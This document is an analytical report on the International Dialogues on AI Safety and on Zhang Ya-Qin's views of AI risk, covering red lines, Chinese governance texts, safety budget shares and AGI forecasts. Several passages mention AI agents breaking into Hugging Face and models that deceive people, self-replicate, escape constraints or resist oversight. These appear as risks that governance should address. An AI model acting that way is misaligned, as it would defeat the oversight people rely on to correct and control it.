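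For biology, the signatories recommended removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, though they admitted that this would only slow its spread. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, which would help even when a model's safeguards fail. They said only that systems from mid-2025 could help non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work, which is consistent with the laboratory trial of novices.

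The London text contains neither the phrase "red line" nor a spending target, and it mentions loss of control only near the end, as a later danger. The signatories asked leading countries to build their own testing capacity and share information, but did not propose a new international body like the one proposed in Venice. Perhaps they thought the United States and China would find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to accept limits on their own companies.

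Outside the series, Zhang co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI.

### What governments took up

Several official Chinese texts resemble the dialogues' statements. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because scientists, companies and officials have been discussing the same risks in many places. Much stronger evidence would be a government document that cited a statement, an official who credited one, or a rule that copied an unusual demand such as the one-third share.

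The closest match in substance is a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, rather than by a ministry. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. An accompanying technical report evaluated 18 models against these red lines and indicators. The laboratory was also a partner in the Shanghai dialogue, two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

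But the idea of a warning level below a red line predates the Venice meeting. Concordia AI reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines two months earlier at the 2024 World AI Conference, Shanghai's yearly AI event. The Venice signatories also wrote that they were building on companies' existing voluntary policies. The laboratory and the dialogue may have influenced each other equally.

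The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions, presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that the association had government support. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), international forums and publications that included senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one ranked below economic growth. This is the best evidence that such meetings can matter, but Carnegie's examples are the British government's Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, not the dialogues.

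At the association's session that month, the organisers released updated safety commitments signed by 22 companies. The companies promise to test their models and assess the risk of abuse in dangerous areas. Concordia AI points out that the text doesn't define its frontier risks, and that companies have disclosed little about what they actually do. The commitments are voluntary, so they fall well short of the Venice statement, under which a developer would have to convince a regulator before releasing a dangerous model.

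The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its proposals include emergency response, sharing threat information, and safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Venice statement also includes mutual recognition and emergency planning. The Shanghai statement is very unlikely to have influenced the plan, because the dialogue ended on 25 July and the conference opened the next day. Concordia AI questioned how much practical effect the plan would have, since no government body had publicly taken responsibility for it.

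Xi Jinping opened the following year's conference on 17 July 2026. ICT4Peace (2026) lists the four principles in his speech as openness, security and human control, inclusivity, and global solidarity. MIRI, a Berkeley research non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, also cites the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also calls for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, and for AI to remain "always" under human control. It warns of threats to critical infrastructure, as the London signatories had three months earlier.

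China's leader now speaks about human control of AI, which is significant, but there is little reason to credit the dialogues in particular. Premier Li Qiang had said in July 2025 that people should always control AI, and a government hardly needs outside scientists to persuade it to stay in control. Chinese leaders also get advice from others, such as Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly three months later that self-improving AI could exceed human control.

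Xi also backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. When Li proposed it in 2025, its stated aims were cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. The international body proposed in Venice would instead have audited safety rules and required states to register models.

Singapore has a more direct connection to the dialogues than China does. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. His institute later put all four founders of the dialogues on the steering committee of its 2026 consensus document. This is evidence that a government body sought out the people behind the dialogues. It is stronger evidence than a resemblance between texts, but it doesn't show that Singapore adopted a particular red line.

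The clearest official agreement between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was not one of the five Beijing lines. The Washington think tank Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue since 2019 that is a closer parallel to the London signatories' concern with non-state actors. Members of both delegations have written essays on whether the two countries could coordinate against such actors' misuse of AI. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, directed the Tsinghua centre at the time of the Venice meeting, so the dialogue and the statements could easily have influenced each other.

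The same centre has published Dong's essay *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which takes up the Venice signatories' interest in verification. She wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how outsiders can check a system without seeing its model weights or trade secrets. She expects the problem to remain political, since countries would still have to agree on where to put the red lines.

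## What Zhang says in his own name

Zhang's speeches, essays and interviews are better evidence of his own views than the joint statements, because he didn't have to agree on the wording with a group. He describes much the same dangers as the joint statements do, but he usually calls for less action.

Zhang was worried about AI before the dialogues began. In May 2023, in CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, he said nations need to put safety and responsibility above technical and industrial advances. In *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士* (2026), an interview with the newspaper *China Economic Times*, he explained why he had signed only one of two open letters on AI risk from 2023. He did not sign the call to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, because he thought that if one company stopped, others would take the chance to speed up. He did sign the short statement that ranked AI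 risk with pandemics and nuclear war, because he thought researchers would otherwise not take the danger seriously enough.

Zhang's objection to the pause is an argument against stopping alone. It doesn't apply to the red lines, because the Beijing signatories wanted rules for every developer, and a company that fears being overtaken has less to lose from a limit its rivals must also follow.

### Three layers of risk

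Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing meeting. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that he expected AI to come into large-scale use within five years and to bring three layers of risk. The first is errors and false information in software. The second arises when software merges with the physical and biological world through robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces. The third involves economic, financial and military systems. The record by the forum's organiser, the China Development Research Foundation (中国发展研究基金会), also includes power networks in the third layer.

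He considered the risk manageable at the time, but expected it to rise quickly once AI spread beyond software. This was partly because models already hallucinate (present false information as fact), and wider use multiplies the effects. He explains this more fully in a collection of his views published by Tsinghua AIR (清华大学智能产业研究院). There he compares large models to an operating system that ends up in every field, including finance and military decision-making, and says the risk will grow exponentially as a result.

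As an invented example, suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions. If it runs a chatbot, the user may notice the wrong answer before acting on it. If it controls a delivery robot, the robot acts on the mistake in the street, perhaps before anyone can step in. If a dozen banks rely on it, one flaw could make them all sell at the same moment. The model is equally reliable in all three cases, but with the robot and the banks, people have less time to correct a mistake and each mistake does more harm than with the chatbot.

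This is a convincing account of accidents, but it fits the Beijing red lines less well. A system could copy itself, attack a network or deceive its testers entirely within software, the layer Zhang treats as the least dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no robot bodies and no role in a bank or a power grid.

Zhang soon revised the scheme. The collected views are undated, but he wrote them in 2024 after the Beijing meeting. In them he groups the physical, financial and military dangers together and makes existential risk the last category. He writes that AI could pose a risk comparable to nuclear weapons or pandemics. According to Concordia AI, he named loss of control, misuse, problems with AI in robots and other machines, and existential risk from general AI at a Shanghai forum on 5 July 2024. He has warned of existential danger in his own words as well as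 by signing statements.

The organisers' accounts don't establish whether Zhang attended the Beijing dialogue, but in the collected views he writes that he was there on 10 March 2024. He also writes that more than 30 experts drafted and signed the statement together over two days. He doesn't say that he convened the meeting or which parts of the text he influenced.

### The five proposals of June 2024

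Zhang made five proposals at the China Development Forum and developed them in an essay of 6 June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI").

He wants regulators to grade models by risk and to set strict standards for uses such as medicine and driving. In the collected views, he writes that ordinary models would need little supervision, but that one like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would need regular assessment and limits on its use. The idea is sensible, but the measures he lists in the essay are mostly ordinary product tests: accuracy, response speed, resource use and privacy protection. A model could do well on all of these and still be able to help someone design a pathogen. The early-warning thresholds that the Venice signatories proposed three months later are better suited to that problem.

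He also wants companies to label AI-generated content as they label advertisements, and he wants every AI agent or robot to have a legally responsible owner. He calls the machine a "subordinate" that must map to a person, a company or another legal entity, so that people can trace responsibility when something goes wrong. This would stop a company from blaming its software. It would do less to prevent harm, since everyone could have known who owned the agents in the Hugging Face breach and the breach could still have happened. The rule would be most useful, but also hardest to enforce, when someone anonymously runs an agent on a downloaded model.

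He asks companies, national foundations and research institutions to devote at least 10 per cent of their investment in large models to research on AI risk. This research would cover policy as well as technical work, such as making models easier to explain.

His passage on red lines is the closest to the Beijing statement. He repeats the first two lines, on autonomous replication or improvement and on power seeking, almost word for word, then ends with an ellipsis, leaving out weapons, cyberattacks and deception. He was probably abbreviating, since the two lines he kept are the first two in the statement and an ellipsis in a list normally means "and so on". The omission could also mean that he cared most about systems escaping human control. At the forum in March he had cited the Beijing statement by name and called on countries to treat its red lines as a shared concern.

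For international coordination, he suggests joint laboratories, common technical standards and a mechanism for cooperating on data privacy and security. These proposals are much milder than the market sanctions in the Beijing plan. In the collected views he goes further, supporting compulsory registration of AI systems above certain capability levels and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, together with all its copies. Both demands closely follow the Oxford statement.

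### When he expects general AI

In the June 2024 essay, Zhang forecast artificial general intelligence within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He bases the date on what he calls a "new Turing test". In the original test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Zhang extends the idea beyond conversation, and he expected AI to master language, images, sound and video within five years, the physical world within ten, and biology and medicine within twenty. He doesn't explain how anyone would run such a test in biology, so it would be hard to say when the forecast had come true. In the collected views he is vaguer and says general AI may take ten or even twenty years.

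Zhang's dates seem late for someone who warns of existential risk, but they depend on a demanding definition of general AI. A system that could attack computer networks better than any person would not meet it unless it could also work in the physical and biological worlds. AI could therefore become very dangerous long before the dates he gives.

He doesn't seem to have published a new date since. His forecasts for robots have shifted later only slightly, if at all. In 2024 he expected AI to pass his test in the physical world within ten years, and in 2025 he predicted roughly human dexterity by about 2035. In June 2026 he told the business publication Waves that general-purpose home robots could take more than ten years (*对话张亚勤*, 2026). That same month, he estimated that an earlier milestone, a ChatGPT-style breakthrough in AI for the physical world, was about five years away (Ge, 2026,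 *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*).

### The 2025 editorial: greater risks, fewer remedies

In 2025, Zhang wrote a two-page editorial, *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), for the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*. Most of it is about industry. He writes that the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months and that the unit cost of running models falls by 90% each year. He predicts that eight to ten companies will dominate frontier models worldwide by 2026, three or four of them Chinese.

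His section on risk is more alarming than the 2024 essay. He raises his rating of the risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields from "low" to "medium". He warns of models that deceive people, escape their constraints and resist human oversight, and says these dangers are most pronounced when developers release new versions. He expects agents to make the risk grow especially fast, because their behaviour is hard to predict and one failure can set off others.

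The rating for weapons is hard to use, because Zhang doesn't say what scale he is using or what evidence changed his assessment. The rating could mean that AI now helps experts, that it helps novices, or only that more people have access to it.

He also thinks the world is becoming less able to manage the risks, with regulation lagging behind the technology and geopolitics hindering cooperation. Yet he proposes only closer global collaboration and new governance mechanisms. He doesn't mention red lines, the 10 per cent or responsible owners for agents. The omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because he was writing a short editorial about opportunity, not a policy paper. It is still striking, because deception and resistance to oversight are among the dangers the dialogues' red lines are meant to address.

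### His statements in 2026

Zhang attended the Boao Forum, a yearly meeting of political and business leaders on the island of Hainan, in March 2026. Tsinghua AIR announced his attendance, but no account of his remarks has been found.

He signed the London statement in April, and in June he gave several interviews, mostly about business. He told Waves that AI as an industry was not a bubble, though individual AI companies could be. Ten companies that grew out of AIR had a combined valuation of about 150 billion yuan, and he said such figures didn't mean much until the companies earned revenue and profit. 中金在线's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026), a promotional article for a talk show, quotes him as confident that people can turn AI into a lovable and obedient "tiger" if they deal effectively with technical, human and systemic risks. He took the image from Geoffrey Hinton, who compares developing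 AI to raising a tiger.

In a September 2026 interview, Zhang HongJiang said that AI has probably crossed some of the Beijing red lines, citing the Hugging Face breach (程程, 2026, *专访张宏江*). The interview is easy to attribute to Zhang Ya-Qin by mistake, but he has made no such claim in any known interview or essay.

His most detailed recent statement is the *China Economic Times* interview of 23 November. He said an agent may split a goal into thousands of steps, and "every step is a risk". He also said some frontier models could find software flaws in bulk and might help people make biological or chemical weapons, so companies had to delay their release and add safeguards. These dangers come from what a model can do even before anyone connects it to a robot or a bank, and his March 2024 scheme largely omits them.

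He also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which one generation of models does most of the work of developing the next and people do less and less. He called this both a great advance and a great risk. The Beijing Statement would forbid it only if it happened without human approval and help, so he can welcome the progress without contradicting the red line. But he didn't say how much human involvement would be enough.

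Zhang sees a paradox in alignment, the effort to make AI understand and follow human values. An AI able to understand those values may already be about as intelligent as a person, and could then develop values of its own. Even strict alignment at the start might fail as the system changes itself. He proposes continuing alignment research throughout a system's development. This proposal is sound but incomplete, because it includes no criterion for when a developer should stop if the research falls behind.

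Zhang sounds more patient about regulation than he did two years earlier. In the collected views he rejected building the technology first and regulating it later, since by then it might be too late. In November 2026 he said it was normal for law to lag behind technology, and acceptable as long as governments corrected it in time. He may have been referring to ordinary applications, because he still wanted constant assessment of the largest models and compared AI regulation to clinical trials, which take place before a drug goes on sale.

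### Ten per cent or a third?

Zhang signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, which call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. Speaking for himself, he has called for 10 per cent, or "10 per cent or more", since March 2024.

| Date | Occasion | Share for risk research | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | China Development Forum | 10 per cent | Yes, citing the Beijing statement |
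| June 2024 | Essay | At least 10 per cent | Yes, repeating two of the five |
| July 2024 | Shanghai forum | 10 per cent | Yes |
| 2025 | Editorial | No figure | No |
| November 2026 | *China Economic Times* interview | 10 per cent | Not among his proposals |

For a developer with a research budget of $100 million, Zhang's figure comes to $10 million and the statements' figure to at least $33 million. A developer that spent $15 million would meet Zhang's figure but spend less than half of the statements' minimum.

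The most charitable reading is that 10 per cent is the minimum Zhang thinks companies might accept now, and a third is the eventual goal. The essay's wording, "or more", supports this, and a developer that spent a third would meet both demands. The two figures may also cover different things, since Zhang usually speaks of *research* on risk, while the statements refer to safety more broadly. A company could then meet both demands by spending 10 per cent on research and the rest of the third on testing, safeguards and monitoring. This explanation is less convincing because, according to Concordia AI's summary of his July 2024 talk, he asked for 10 per cent of research and development efforts to go to safety in general.

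He doesn't call 10 per cent a step towards one third in any of these speeches, essays or interviews, and he hasn't increased the figure in more than two and a half years, although he now considers the risks greater. *China Economic Times* reports both numbers in the same article without asking him about the difference. He probably signed the higher figure as part of a package he broadly supported, so 10 per cent is the better figure to cite as his own.

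### An open-source future with limits?

In the 2025 editorial, Zhang predicted that about 80 per cent of the AI ecosystem would be open source and 20 per cent closed. He also welcomed open source for spreading knowledge and making it easier for newcomers to innovate. In April 2026 he signed the London statement, which calls for limits on some open-weight releases.

These positions are fairly easy to reconcile. The 80 per cent figure is a forecast for the whole ecosystem, which could consist mostly of small or specialised models, while the London limits apply to frontier models with dangerous abilities. If developers released 800 of 1,000 models openly and then held back the five most dangerous for six months, the open share would hardly change. He was already concerned about open models in the collected views, where he wanted compulsory registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives,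 and wrote that risk and governance matter equally for open and closed models.

Open release creates a practical difficulty for Zhang that is more serious than the contradiction. He wants every agent to have a traceable owner, and he wants governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no government can be sure of finding all the copies. His proposals therefore depend on checks before release, which become more important as more frontier models are open.
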